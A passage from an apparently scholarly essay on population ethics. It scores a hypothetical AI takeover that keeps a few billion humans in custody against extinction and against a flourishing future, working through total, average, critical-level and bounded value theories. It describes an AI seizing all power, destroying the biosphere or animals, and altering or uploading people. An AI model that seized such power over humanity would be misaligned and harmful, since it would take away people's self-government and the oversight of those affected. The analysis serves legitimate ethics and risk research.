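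The last row of the table shows the same problem for custody. At welfare 0.9, the kept people are nearly as well off as the average person so far, and all have lives worth living. Yet custody ranks below extinction, and on a critical-level view the loss grows without limit, in proportion to the number of people kept at that level. The standard average view also ranks custody at 0.9 below extinction, but its loss is limited because the overall average can never fall below 0.9, however long custody lasts.

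An axiology doesn't settle what anyone ought to do, so someone could rank extinction above custody at 0.9 and still think that nobody may bring extinction about. Broome similarly suggests that a couple who could make the world better by having a child may do nothing wrong by choosing not to. But separating value from obligation doesn't explain why a million years of good lives would make the world worse.

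Animals make it even harder to choose c. Mogensen argues that if c is high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, most animals probably fall below it even if their lives are good for them. The world would then be better with hardly any animals, and humanity's destruction of wildlife would no longer count much against it. The reference case leaves animals out, but including them could easily outweigh the value of custody. With c = 1, an animal at welfare 0.01 contributes −0.99, so preventing about ten billion such lives would do as much good as custody does in total. The United States alone produced nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. If an AI kept people in a shelter and let the biosphere die, the loss of the biosphere could easily be a larger benefit, on this view, than keeping the people alive.

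According to Mogensen, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson respond by setting a different critical level for each species. If the point of c is to favour lives that are unified over time, it should be lower for creatures with little sense of their own past and future, and zero for those that live only in the present. But if c is zero for ants, enough ants with barely good lives are better than any population of flourishing humans, which is another form of the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who adopted c to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion therefore can't make this exception, although someone who adopted it to favour unified lives might.

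### From a level to a range

Many of these difficulties come from treating a life just below c as bad for the world. Critical-range views avoid this by replacing the single level with a band of levels. Adding a life above the band improves an outcome, and adding one below the band worsens it. Adding a life within the band makes the outcome neither better nor worse than it was, but not equally good either. Philosophers call the outcomes with and without that life *incommensurable*. Broome illustrates the idea with Sartre's student, who must choose between staying with his mother and leaving to fight for France. The two options serve such different values that perhaps neither is better, even though they are not equally good.

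Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1996), in *Quasi-orderings and population ethics*, developed incomplete rankings of this kind from a suggestion by Parfit. In Thornley's formulation, one outcome is at least as good as another only if its value is at least as high when calculated at each critical level in the range.

Suppose that the range runs from 0.5 to 2.5. Custody at welfare 2 is better than extinction by 1.5 × 10¹⁰ if c is 0.5, but worse by 5 × 10⁹ if c is 2.5. Because the ranking depends on c, custody is neither better nor worse than extinction. The flourishing future is also neither better nor worse than extinction, since it is better by 1.5 × 10¹⁷ at the bottom of the range and worse by 5 × 10¹⁶ at the top. It is also neither better nor worse than custody. None of the three outcomes ranks above another, so custody has no score.

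If the range instead runs from 0.5 to 1.5, custody is better than extinction at every critical level in the range, and the flourishing future is better still. The custody score is 10⁻⁷ at every level. So when people are equally well off in custody and the flourishing future, a critical-range view gives custody either the same score as the total view or no score.

Custody can gain an advantage if the kept people are better off. Suppose the range is 0.5 to 2.5, the kept lives are at 3, and lives in the flourishing future are still at 2. Custody, unlike the flourishing future, is then definitely better than extinction. But it is not better than the flourishing future, because the flourishing future has far more value when c is 0.5.

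In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) show that the band used in the calculations need not match the set of welfare levels at which an added life is incommensurable with no life. For example, a life at 0.5 contributes zero value if c is 0.5 and negative value if c is any other level in the band, so adding it makes the outcome worse even though 0.5 is in the band.

In *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2025), the same economists propose a more general approach. They keep a single critical level but count one outcome as better than another only if its critical-level total is higher by a margin, which can depend on the difference in population size. If the margin is one unit per person of difference and c is 1.5, the result is the same as with a range from 0.5 to 2.5. Other margins treat custody and the flourishing future differently.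 With c = 1 and a fixed margin of 10¹² whenever the populations differ in size, custody's gain of 10¹⁰ over extinction is too small, so custody is neither better nor worse than extinction. The flourishing future's gain of 10¹⁷ is large enough to make it better than both.

### Greedy neutrality

Broome rejects critical ranges when they are meant to capture the intuition that extra lives are neutral. His argument compares three outcomes, A, B and C. B adds a woman to A whose welfare is within the neutral range, and everyone else is just as well off as in A. C has the same people as B, but one man lives sixty years instead of eighty, and the woman is so much better off that C is better than B overall, though her welfare is still within the range.

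Adding the woman is neutral, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, so C is not worse than A either, because if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet C differs from A only in that the man loses twenty years and a woman exists whose existence is supposed to be neutral. Something bad plus something neutral should be bad. Broome calls this kind of neutrality *greedy* because a neutral addition can stop a bad change from making the outcome worse and, in other examples, stop a good change from making it better.

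Broome's *Climate Change and Population Ethics* applies this to climate change, which will kill very many people and also change how many are born. If neutrality is greedy, the change in population could cancel the badness of the deaths, so that climate change would not be bad overall. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the neutral range for a single neutral level. He allows that this level may be vague, so that it is indeterminate which of several levels is the right one.

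An AI takeover would raise the same problem. Suppose the takeover halves the lifetime welfare of the eight billion people now alive, a loss of 4 × 10⁹ units, and the AI then keeps 10¹⁰ people at welfare 2. With a critical range from 0.5 to 2.5, this outcome is not worse than an extinction in which everyone now alive lives out a full life and nobody has children. The kept lives could offset a loss of up to 1.5 × 10¹⁰ units, more than the total lifetime welfare of everyone now alive. The total view also lets the kept lives make up for such losses, because it counts those lives as good. The critical-range view lets them offset the harm even though it does not count adding them as an improvement.

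Some philosophers accept greediness. Rabinowicz (2009) argues in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality* that it is acceptable, and that two outcomes can be incommensurable because it is permissible to prefer either one. On this account, adding a neutral life is not like adding zero, so a bad thing and a neutral thing need not add up to a bad thing. Frick also defends neutrality against Broome's objection and, like Grill, thinks humanity's survival matters for its own sake.

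These replies show that a critical range is consistent, but it is still not much use for judging a takeover. Neutrality was attractive because it seemed to let us set aside effects on population size and look at what happens to everyone else. If neutrality is greedy, we can't do that, and most outcomes go unranked when their populations differ greatly in size.

Thornley also presents a more extreme case, in which the neutral lives contain some happiness and nothing bad. With a range from 0.5 to 2.5, these could be lives at welfare 1. Suppose 10¹⁹ such lives are added to a population of 10¹⁷ people at welfare 100. If c is 2.5, the added lives count against this outcome so heavily that it has less value than one with ten billion people at −100. So a world in which everyone has a good life is not better than one in which everyone is in torment.

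### Imprecise exchange rates

Thornley instead places the imprecision inside each life. Some trades between good and bad experiences are clearly worthwhile and others are clearly not, but many have no precise answer. His Imprecise Exchange Rates View therefore records happiness and suffering separately. In the simplest version, happiness gets a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and suffering gets the rest. An outcome is at least as good as another only if its weighted happiness minus its weighted suffering is at least as high for every weight in that range.

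On this view, a life with some happiness and no suffering always makes an outcome better. A life with neither makes no difference, so adding one can't cancel out other gains or losses. The view also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, because a life improves the world exactly when it is good for the person living it. It does not avoid every form of the Repugnant Conclusion, since a large enough population of lives with a little happiness and no suffering is better than any population of excellent lives.

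Custody still scores very low on this view even when lives in custody and in the flourishing future are quite different in kind. Suppose that each kept person has 4 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, while each person in the flourishing future has 10 of happiness and 6 of suffering. The kept person's life is better if happiness has a weight of 0.4, and the other life is better if it has a weight of 0.6, so neither is better overall. But custody's score stays between about 0.6 and 2.5 ten-millionths, because the flourishing future has ten million times as many people.

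If each life in the flourishing future contained 8 units of suffering instead of 6, its value would be negative at a weight of 0.4 and positive at a weight of 0.6. That future would then be neither better nor worse than extinction, but custody would still be better than extinction.

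## How people who exist in every outcome change the scores

People who exist in every outcome cancel out of the comparison on a critical-level view, but they affect it on the average view and on variable-value views. This is why custody scores 0.09 when the average includes all of human history and 1 when it includes only future people.

Humans are a small part of the population that exists in every outcome. Animals have lived on Earth for hundreds of millions of years, and there may be civilisations too far away to be affected by anything on Earth. When the average includes these lives, custody typically scores between a thousandth and a ten-millionth, and whether it is better than extinction can depend on how well off distant aliens are.

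### Separability

The *background population* is everyone who exists at the same welfare level in all the outcomes we compare. They can be different individuals in different outcomes, because Tarsney and Thomas define the background by how many lives each outcome is sure to contain at each level. A view is *separable* if its ranking never depends on the background. Wilkinson states the condition more formally in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*: outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if and only if A with some further events C added is at least as good as B with C added.

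On the average view, people who exist in both outcomes can change which outcome ranks higher. Suppose an AI will keep either ten billion people at welfare 2 or one billion people at welfare 5. If nobody else ever lives, the smaller group gives the higher average. If ten billion other people at welfare 0 exist in both outcomes, the average is 1 with the larger group and about 0.45 with the smaller one. The ranking reverses, although the AI's choice makes no difference to those other people.

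This is the general form of the objection that research on the ancient Egyptians can't be relevant to whether we should have children. Wilkinson finds it just as obvious that events in distant galaxies are irrelevant if our choices can't affect them.

Some failures of separability are easier to accept. Tarsney and colleagues describe a view on which inequality is bad only between people who have certain relationships, such as trading with each other or belonging to the same political community. On this view, it might be bad to create someone with a slightly good life who would be much worse off than the rest of their community. One can reject this conclusion, but the person at least has a connection to their neighbours, whereas an ancient Egyptian has none to someone living in an AI's shelter a million years from now.

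Full separability rules out most alternatives to the total view. Together with a few other conditions, such as that any two outcomes can be compared and that making someone better off improves an outcome, it implies that an outcome's value is a sum with one term for each life. According to Tarsney and colleagues, this leaves the total view, critical-level views and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. On all of these, custody scores 10⁻⁷ as long as a life at welfare 2 adds value. A much higher score in the reference case therefore requires giving up separability or one of the other conditions. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View gives up separability but tries to limit the departure from it, since on that view only similar lives affect each other's value.

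Separability is harder to defend for gambles than for sure outcomes. Wilkinson reports a proof by Jeffrey Russell that, if "better than" is transitive, extending separability to risky options contradicts *stochastic dominance*. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Comparing sure outcomes, such as custody and extinction, requires only the weaker version of separability, which doesn't cover gambles.

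### Why a large background turns averages into sums

Tarsney and Thomas prove that as the background population grows, the average view's rankings come to match those of a critical-level view whose critical level is the background population's average welfare. They credit Carl Shulman with sketching the argument, without the formal results, in a 2014 blog post.

The proof starts from the earlier formula for the change in the average, here when n people with average welfare w join a background of B people with average welfare z:

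n(w − z) ÷ (B + n)

The numerator is the value that the new people contribute on a critical-level view with c = z. So the change in the average is that value divided by the size of the whole population.

Suppose two options add n₁ and n₂ people, and their critical-level values are C₁ and C₂. The average view ranks the first option higher if

C₁ ÷ (B + n₁) > C₂ ÷ (B + n₂)

When B is much larger than n₁ and n₂, the two denominators are almost equal, so the option with the higher critical-level value comes out ahead. We can find out how large B has to be by multiplying out. If C₁ is greater than C₂, the average view agrees with the critical-level view whenever

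B > (n₁C₂ − n₂C₁) ÷ (C₁ − C₂)

In the AI's choice between the two groups, the strangers have an average welfare of 0, so C₁ is 2 × 10¹⁰ and C₂ is 5 × 10⁹. The formula gives a threshold of two billion strangers. A background population can sometimes reverse a ranking without being enormous, but no single size is large enough for every choice.

The same reasoning applies to distances between outcomes. When B is very large, each option's gain is close to its critical-level value divided by B. B cancels when one gain is divided by another, so the custody score also approaches its value on the critical-level view.

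Variable-value views multiply f(average welfare) by g(N), where g is concave and rises toward a ceiling L. Adding people changes both factors, but the change in g becomes negligible as B grows. Because g is concave, its slope beyond B is at most its average slope between B/2 and B. If B is large, g is already so close to L at B/2 that it hardly rises over that interval. Adding n people therefore changes g by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/B.

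That leaves the change in f, which is roughly the slope of f at z multiplied by the change in the average. The total gain is therefore close to

L × (slope of f at z) × n(w − z) ÷ B

The options differ only in n(w − z), which is again the critical-level value. How large the background population must be for close agreement depends on g. If g is almost linear up to 10³⁰ people, the view behaves like the total view for all smaller populations.

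Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for views that subtract a penalty for inequality, which come to match additive views that usually give priority to the badly off. The rank-discounted theory on which custody scored 0.99995 is an exception. Suppose a great many aliens live at welfare 2.01. Adding one kept person at 2 moves every alien one step further along the ranking, which reduces all their weights. With enough aliens, this loss exceeds the gain from adding any number of people at welfare 3, because those people come after all the aliens and have almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas call this the Snobbish Conclusion and say it seems crazy to them.

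### How large the background is

Tarsney and Thomas use the number of animals alive today to estimate how many have ever lived. They start with at least 10¹¹ wild mammals and assume that one in ten dies each year, which is very conservative because most small animals live much less than ten years. If there have always been at least this many mammals in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived in that time. The same method gives 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates, mostly fish, over the last 500 million years. Some invertebrates may have welfare too.

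These totals are comparable to or larger than the 10¹⁷ lives of the flourishing future in the reference case. Tarsney and Thomas use the same figure for a human population of ten billion that survives on Earth for another billion years. Nick Bostrom estimates that a civilisation that spread through space and ran minds on computers might contain 10⁵² lives, which would make all of Earth's animals negligible by comparison.

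Even then, a larger background population may exist elsewhere. The whole universe is at least 154 times as large as the region humanity could ever reach. If civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of reach. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this than in their animal estimates, since nobody knows whether other civilisations exist.

The average welfare of the background population is even harder to estimate. If small animals make up most of it, the average is probably near zero, and may well be slightly negative, because they live briefly and many die soon after birth. If members of advanced civilisations make up most of it, Tarsney and Thomas say that the average can't be predicted.

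### Custody with a large background

The table shows how custody scores on the standard average view when lives at welfare 0 are added to the humans of the reference case. The 10¹³ figure is Tarsney and Thomas's most cautious estimate for mammals, which weights each animal in proportion to its lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

| Other lives in the background | Custody score |
| --- | --- |
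| none | 0.09 |
| 10¹³ | 0.001 |
| 6.6 × 10¹⁷ (mammals since the dinosaurs) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10²⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

With a background population of 10²⁰, the average view gives custody the same score as the total view. Ten billion kept people barely change the average across so many lives. The flourishing future also changes it only slightly, but by ten million times as much as custody does.

When the background is larger than the kept population and smaller than the flourishing future, the score on the average view is roughly the number of kept people divided by the size of the background, so making the flourishing future larger doesn't change it. If that future had 10⁵² lives and the background were Earth's vertebrates, custody would score about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ on the average view and 10⁻⁴² on the total view. The two scores become about equal only when the background is much larger than the flourishing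 future.

Variable-value views have the same problem. When g(N) = N ÷ (N + k), adding animals at welfare 0 has the same effect as increasing k. With k = 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ animals, custody scores 0.001, the same as on the average view.

Tarsney and Thomas work out how much the present generation should sacrifice to avoid an existential catastrophe. They count any event that drastically reduces the size of the future population, whether or not humanity dies out, so custody counts. In their example, ten billion people are alive at welfare 1, and 10¹⁷ people will later live at welfare 2 unless a catastrophe happens. The chance of a catastrophe is 50%, and the background population is at welfare 0. The last column gives the ratio of the welfare each living person should give up to the resulting reduction in risk, when both are small.

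| View | Background | Sacrifice per unit of risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | none | 2 |
| Average | 10¹³ | 4,000 |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Critical level of 0 | any size | 2 × 10⁷ |

Without a background, reducing the risk by one in a billion is worth two billionths of a unit of welfare from each living person. With a background of 10²⁰, the same reduction is worth 0.02 units each, or 2% of each person's lifetime welfare. With either of the larger backgrounds, these figures barely change if the catastrophe leaves 10¹⁰ people in custody at welfare 2, because those people offset so little of the loss.

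All of this assumes we know the background is large. Without that certainty, Tarsney and Thomas's result doesn't carry over to gambles, and even a little doubt can raise custody's score a great deal. Suppose there is a 99% chance that 10²⁰ other creatures have lives at welfare 0, and a 1% chance that no creature except humans has any welfare at all. If we compare the expected gains in average welfare, custody scores about 0.08. If the chance of the second case is only one in ten thousand, custody still scores 0.004. The unlikely case accounts for most of the score because humanity can change the average much more when few others exist.

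This is the best defence of a higher score for someone who maximises expected average welfare, but it requires doubting that any mammal has ever felt anything, which is hard to take seriously. Doubt about aliens is much more reasonable but barely raises the score, because mammals alone reduce it to 1.2 ten-millionths. The defence also makes custody's score depend mostly on a hypothesis that its defender thinks is almost certainly false.

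### A miserable or a blissful background

When the background population is large enough, its average welfare acts as the critical level. Nobody chooses this level for its moral plausibility, and the level is unknown if the background population is mostly alien.

Counting animals improves custody's score in one respect. With only humans in the average, custody at welfare 0.9 scores −0.009 because it is below the past average of 1. Adding about 11 billion animals at welfare 0, far fewer than the wild mammals alive today, brings the past average below 0.9, so custody ranks above extinction. With 10¹³ animals, custody scores about 0.0004 if people in the flourishing future still have welfare 2.

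A miserable background population makes it far too easy for added lives to count as an improvement. Suppose 10²⁰ animals have an average welfare of −0.1. Keeping 10¹⁰ people at −0.05 raises the average, so it counts as better than extinction even though every one of those lives is bad for the person living it. Keeping twice as many people counts as about twice as good. This is the same problem as Hell Three, which the standard average view avoided only because past human lives had been good overall.

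A blissful background has the opposite effect. With 10²⁰ aliens at welfare 10, custody at welfare 2 lowers the average and ranks below extinction. The flourishing future lowers it ten million times as much and is the worst of the three outcomes, so the custody score no longer applies. If Earth's 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates are at welfare 0, only 1,250 alien civilisations, each with 10¹⁷ people at welfare 10, would bring the average up to 2. With any more, humanity's best future would rank below its extinction, even though the human lives in each outcome are the same as before.

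If the kept people are at welfare level 2, the flourishing future is at 3 and the background average is 2.5, then custody scores about −10⁻⁷, which is worse than extinction, and the flourishing future is better than extinction.

The blissful aliens also make the average view's sadistic verdicts worse. If an AI will keep either ten billion people at welfare 2 or five billion whom it torments at −5, keeping the tormented group lowers the average less. Tarsney and Thomas call the general problem Strong Sadistic Addition: on the average view, given a suitable background population, adding any group, however miserable, can be better than adding some other group whose members all have good lives.

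With a background population of 10²⁰ lives at welfare 0, the average view also leads to a result called Repugnant Addition, because it ranks adding 10¹⁵ people at 0.01 above adding ten billion people at 100. The average view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only when we compare whole populations, and nobody can create or destroy a whole population, because the past already exists. This removes much of the reason for adopting the view. The average view leads to both a repugnant conclusion and a strongly sadistic one, depending on who else exists, whereas any standard additive view leads to only one of them.

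The average view also lets others manipulate the people who hold it. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, everyone in the Milky Way accepts the average view, and everyone in the Andromeda galaxy accepts the total view. The Andromedans create astronomical numbers of small animals with bland lives and send the Milky Way proof. People in the Milky Way must then act almost exactly as the total view requires. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a particularly strong objection, since nearly everyone is open to manipulation of some kind.

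### Leaving some lives out

A defender of the average view could exclude most of the background population by counting only lives in our causal future, the part of the universe that our actions could in principle affect. This leaves out the dead and most aliens. Tarsney and Thomas discuss this option, and their objections to ignoring the dead apply to it too.

They also object that the future we can affect has its own background population. Most choices barely change how many wild animals will live at each welfare level over the next century, even if they change which animals these are. This background includes at least 10¹² mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates. If these animals have welfare 0 and live in all three outcomes, custody's score on the future-only average view falls from 1 to 0.01 when only the mammals are counted, and to 0.0001 when all vertebrates are.

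This objection is weaker for an AI takeover than for ordinary choices, because an AI with total power might change how many animals there are. But the results are no better if it does. Suppose that extinction and the flourishing future each leave 10¹⁴ animals at welfare 0, but that under custody the AI wipes them all out. The only future lives in custody are then human ones at welfare 2, and custody scores slightly above 1. Custody beats the flourishing future because the AI has removed animals that would have lowered the average, even though their lives were neither good nor bad.

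Grill proposed averaging within each generation and adding up the averages, partly so that the welfare of the ancient Egyptians would not affect whether we should have children now. But Tarsney and colleagues point out that being born at the same time doesn't make two lives relevant to each other either. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child had no more reason than we do to consider how well the Egyptians were living. It would also be strange to postpone having a child because a large brood of cicadas will hatch this year. There may also be no fact about which distant aliens belong to our generation, since special relativity implies that observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of distant events.

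Counting animals also removes custody's advantage on this version. Suppose 10¹² mammals at welfare 0 are born in every century. One million kept people at welfare 2 then raise a century's average by two millionths, while a hundred billion people in the flourishing future raise it by about 0.18. Custody's score falls from 0.01 to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷.

Giving animals less weight also shrinks the background. Mogensen notes that philosophers disagree about whether a mouse's pain matters less than an equally intense human pain. Many think it does, while others think the two matter equally. Tarsney and Thomas take a weight of 1/50 for mice from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who defends a hierarchy in which animals count for less than people. If all mammals have this weight, those that have lived since the dinosaurs count as about 10¹⁶ people, and custody scores about a millionth.

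The score stays above half of 0.09 only if each of these mammals counts for less than about a six-millionth of a person. If animals count for nothing, the score returns to 0.09, because past humans still count. It could be higher only if some humans were left out too.

### Counting only humanity's difference

Custody might also score higher if the value of an outcome has an upper limit, since a small population could then achieve much of the maximum value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this depends on whether the limit applies to the universe as a whole or only to the difference that humanity makes to it.

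Suppose the value of the universe is T ÷ (T + K), where T is the total welfare in it and K is the amount of welfare at which the value reaches half its maximum. Let K be 2 × 10¹⁰, and suppose the universe already contains 10²⁰ units of welfare that humanity can't affect. The curve is almost straight over the small range that humanity can affect, so custody scores 10⁻⁷, as on the total view. This result requires a lot of welfare elsewhere, and many creatures wouldn't be enough if their lives were at exactly 0, since they would add nothing to T.

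If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, T is the welfare that humanity adds from now on. Custody adds 2 × 10¹⁰ units and reaches half the limit, while the flourishing future reaches almost all of it. Custody therefore scores 0.5, regardless of how many aliens there are.

This is the most promising way to keep a high score, but Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. For example, suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. One option adds 10 in either case, so the whole universe ends up worth 10 or 20. Another adds 21 if the rest is worth 0 and 1 if the rest is worth 10, so the whole ends up worth 21 or 11. The second option is better because it gives equal chances of 11 and 21, rather than 10 and 20. But if the value assigned to humanity's difference has a limit of 1 and reaches half of it at a difference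 of 10, the first option scores 0.5 and the second only 0.38, so the view ranks the worse option higher.

The scores also depend on how we combine goods and bads. One method adds up all the goods and applies the limit to their total, then does the same for the bads and subtracts the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this more natural than combining them before applying the limit, but they show that tiny amounts of bad can then dominate. They imagine a civilisation that fills all 10²² stars within reach and uses one part in 10²² of its resources, about one solar system's worth, for something bad. If a solar system of goods is enough to reach half the upper limit, that many bads would cancel half the maximum value.

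On this method, custody can score far above 1. If K stays at 2 × 10¹⁰ for both goods and bads, and bads amount to 1% of goods in both custody and the flourishing future, the flourishing future has a value of only about 0.00001, because its goods and bads both come so close to their limits that they almost cancel. Custody is too small for its bads to add up to much, so its value is 0.49 and it scores about 50,000. A world of ten billion captives would therefore be vastly better than one with ten million times as many free people and the same ratio of bads to goods. If there were no limit on bads, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think plausible, the flourishing future would be far worse than extinction.

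The other method subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit. Custody then scores about 0.5 again, but Moorhouse and MacAskill describe another strange result. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering and just enough good elsewhere to offset it exactly, it would be as good as extinction. Adding one happy civilisation around a single star would make it a mostly great future, even though almost nothing about it had changed. If value has no lower limit, or a very low one, the view may also favour extinction, because even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

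Someone who accepts all this still has to explain why the limit should be so low. If K is 2 × 10¹³ instead of 2 × 10¹⁰, custody scores 0.001.

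## How well off the kept people would be, and whether lives or years are counted

The reference case gives each kept person a lifetime welfare of 2, the same as a person in the flourishing future. This represents a long, healthy and comfortable life under an AI that holds all the power, and philosophers disagree about how good such a life would be for the person living it. On the total view, the disagreement hardly matters. If a kept life is worth 0.8 instead of 2, custody's score falls from 1.0 ten-millionth to 0.4 ten-millionths. On the standard average view, the same change lowers the score from 0.09 to −0.018, so custody ranks below extinction.

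### Comfort without power

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. One of them, hedonism, holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, having no power over the future harms the kept people only if it makes them feel worse, for instance through humiliation or boredom. Not knowing their situation might even help them. The standard test of hedonism is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which gives people whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing that none of it is real. Nozick thinks that plugging in would be a mistake. A consistent hedonist has to reply that nothing is missing from such a life, so an AI could put people in the machine without telling them and still give them excellent lives.

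Desire theories hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get that from the experience machine. On these theories, being kept by an AI would lower the welfare of some generations more than others. Many people alive at the takeover would want humanity to govern itself, and they would lose something even if the AI hid the takeover from them. Their descendants might never want self-government, in which case they wouldn't have this loss.

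A monk raised in a monastery from early childhood is in a similar position. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he might be better off, but he stays because he has no idea what those lives are like. Some desire theorists respond by asking what he would want if he were fully informed. This only partly helps with custody, because on a desire theory people benefit only from getting things they actually want. If a kept person would want self-government only after learning about their situation, a desire theorist can discount their contentment, but can't count self-government as something they want and lack.

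An AI could also change what people want. Parfit imagines a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. If every satisfied desire adds to welfare, becoming addicted makes the user better off. Desire theorists can avoid this conclusion by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This reply works only if people object to having their desires changed, and an AI could design people from birth not to object.

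On objective-list theories, some things are good for people apart from the pleasure or satisfaction they bring. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship and achievement, and some include autonomy. If knowledge is on the list, a contented person who is wrong about who runs the world lacks something good. Autonomy is harder to assess because it has more than one meaning. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) connects it both with acting on second-order desires, which are desires about what kind of person to be, and with freedom from anyone else's arbitrary power. An AI that held all the power could let people act on their second-order desires, but they would still be subject to its arbitrary power, however kindly it behaved.

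How much this lowers a kept person's welfare depends on whose life it is compared with. Hardly anyone in history has had a say in humanity's long-run future, and many people have lived under a master or a king. The average past life counts as 1 unit of welfare, so a kept life falls below 1 only if it is worse overall than that average. In a flourishing future with a hundred billion people alive at a time, each person's share of control would also be tiny. The comparison matters for achievement too, because an AI would make most discoveries before the kept people could, but so might the AIs of a flourishing future. So anyone who thinks custody is much worse for each individual probably has to hold that belonging to a self-governing humanity is good for people even when they have almost no influence over it.

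On hybrid theories, the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them, so the loss could fade after a few generations, as it could on desire theories.

### From a preserved Earth to uploaded minds

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt doesn't estimate how well people would live on a preserved Earth, in a shelter or as uploads.

On a preserved Earth, people could keep their homes, families and work, and perhaps their governments, as long as these didn't threaten the AI. A welfare of 2 is plausible for them on hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. If the biosphere were gone and people lived in a shelter, they would have no open country and far fewer ways to live. Hedonists could still rate these lives highly if the AI kept everyone entertained. On a desire theory, the first generation would lose most, because they would remember what was outside. On an objective-list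 theory, people could still have friendship and art, but their autonomy would be worth less because they would have so little to choose between.

Uploads vary even more. *Sanctuary for Humans* lists running minds at different speeds and copying people among the advantages of virtual life. If uploads are conscious, a hedonist has no reason to rate their lives below biological ones. Others think the value of these lives depends largely on whether uploads make real choices and share their world with real people. Many of hedonism's critics would still object to an experience machine that had both features.

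Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person would not accept it on reflection, and he says the same of rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. By this definition, a world of cheerful minds could count as human extinction, though the custody score would still include those minds' welfare. A commenter on his notes expects a worse outcome, in which low-fidelity simulated humans praise the AI around the clock. It isn't clear that these simulated humans would have any welfare.

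An AI might also alter the people it keeps. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a drive to preserve humans might breed a version of them without music or loneliness. On hedonism, removing loneliness could make their lives better. On an objective-list theory that includes aesthetic appreciation, removing music would make their lives worse, even if nobody missed it. On a desire theory, people who had never wanted music would be no worse off without it.

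### The level a kept life has to exceed

Each view sets its own level of welfare that a kept life must exceed for custody to rank above extinction. A hedonist might put life in a comfortable shelter at 2, while an objective-list theorist might put it at 0.8 because the people there have so little autonomy and know so little about their situation.

| View | Level to exceed | Life at 2 | Life at 0.8 |
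| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | 0 | passes | passes |
| Critical level of 0.5 | 0.5 | passes | passes |
| Critical level of 1 | 1 | passes | fails |
| Average view, past humans only | 1 | passes | fails |
| Average view, with 10¹³ animals at 0 | 0.01 | passes | passes |
| Average view, with 10²⁰ aliens at 10 | about 10 | fails | fails |

A life at 0.8 is good for the person living it, so it passes on the total view. On the average view, it fails if only humans count but passes easily if animals count too. A hedonist and an objective-list theorist can therefore disagree about whether custody is better than extinction even if they share an axiology or agree about how good the life is.

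Disputes about autonomy matter most when the level a life must exceed is close to the past human average. On the total view, someone who thinks custody is worse than extinction has to believe that the kept people's lives are bad for them. Few people would say that of most subjects of past kings. On a critical-level view, they only have to believe that those lives fall somewhat below c, which is much easier to believe of people in a shelter.

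### Ten-thousand-year lives

An AI with advanced medicine, or one that kept people as uploads, could make their lives very long. Suppose it still keeps a million people at a time for a million years, but each lives 10,000 years with a lifetime welfare of 200, instead of 100 years with a lifetime welfare of 2. Each year is as good as before, and total welfare is still 2 × 10¹⁰, but only 10⁸ people ever live in custody, instead of 10¹⁰. Average welfare over all of human history rises from about 1.09 to about 1.20.

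Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, discusses a simpler case, comparing five billion people who live for 200 years with five billion who live for 100 years and are then replaced by another five billion who live for the next 100. If every year is equally good, the total view ranks the two outcomes equally, but the average view and critical-level views rank the longer lives higher. If the critical level c is 1, a critical-level view subtracts 9.9 × 10⁹ fewer units from the value of custody when the kept people live long lives.

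The table shows the custody scores. In the middle column, people in the flourishing future still live a hundred years at welfare 2. In the last column, they also live 10,000 years at welfare 200, and there are 10¹⁵ of them instead of 10¹⁷.

| View | Hundred-year lives in both | Long lives in custody only | Long lives in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total view | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Critical level of 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
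| Average view, past humans only | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Average view, with 10²⁰ animals at 0 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Variable-value view, k = 10⁸, future people only | 0.99 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Generation averages added up | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The middle column is hard to defend as a forecast, since a flourishing humanity would probably extend its lifespans too. If it did, custody's score on the standard average view would fall to 0.001, because the flourishing future would raise the average to nearly 200, while custody would still raise it only to 1.20.

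The last row uses the version Grill proposed. Its middle score of 1 assumes that births are spread evenly, so that every century has a generation with an average of 200. If the AI instead created a million people at once every 10,000 years, only a hundred centuries would have any births. The score would then drop back to 0.01, even though the same number of people would live equally good lives.

On critical-level views, longer lives can also change whether custody is better than extinction. If c is 2.1, custody is worse than extinction by 10⁹ units when people live a hundred years, but better by about 2 × 10¹⁰ when they live 10,000 years, even though no year of anyone's life is any better.

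### Counting years instead of lives

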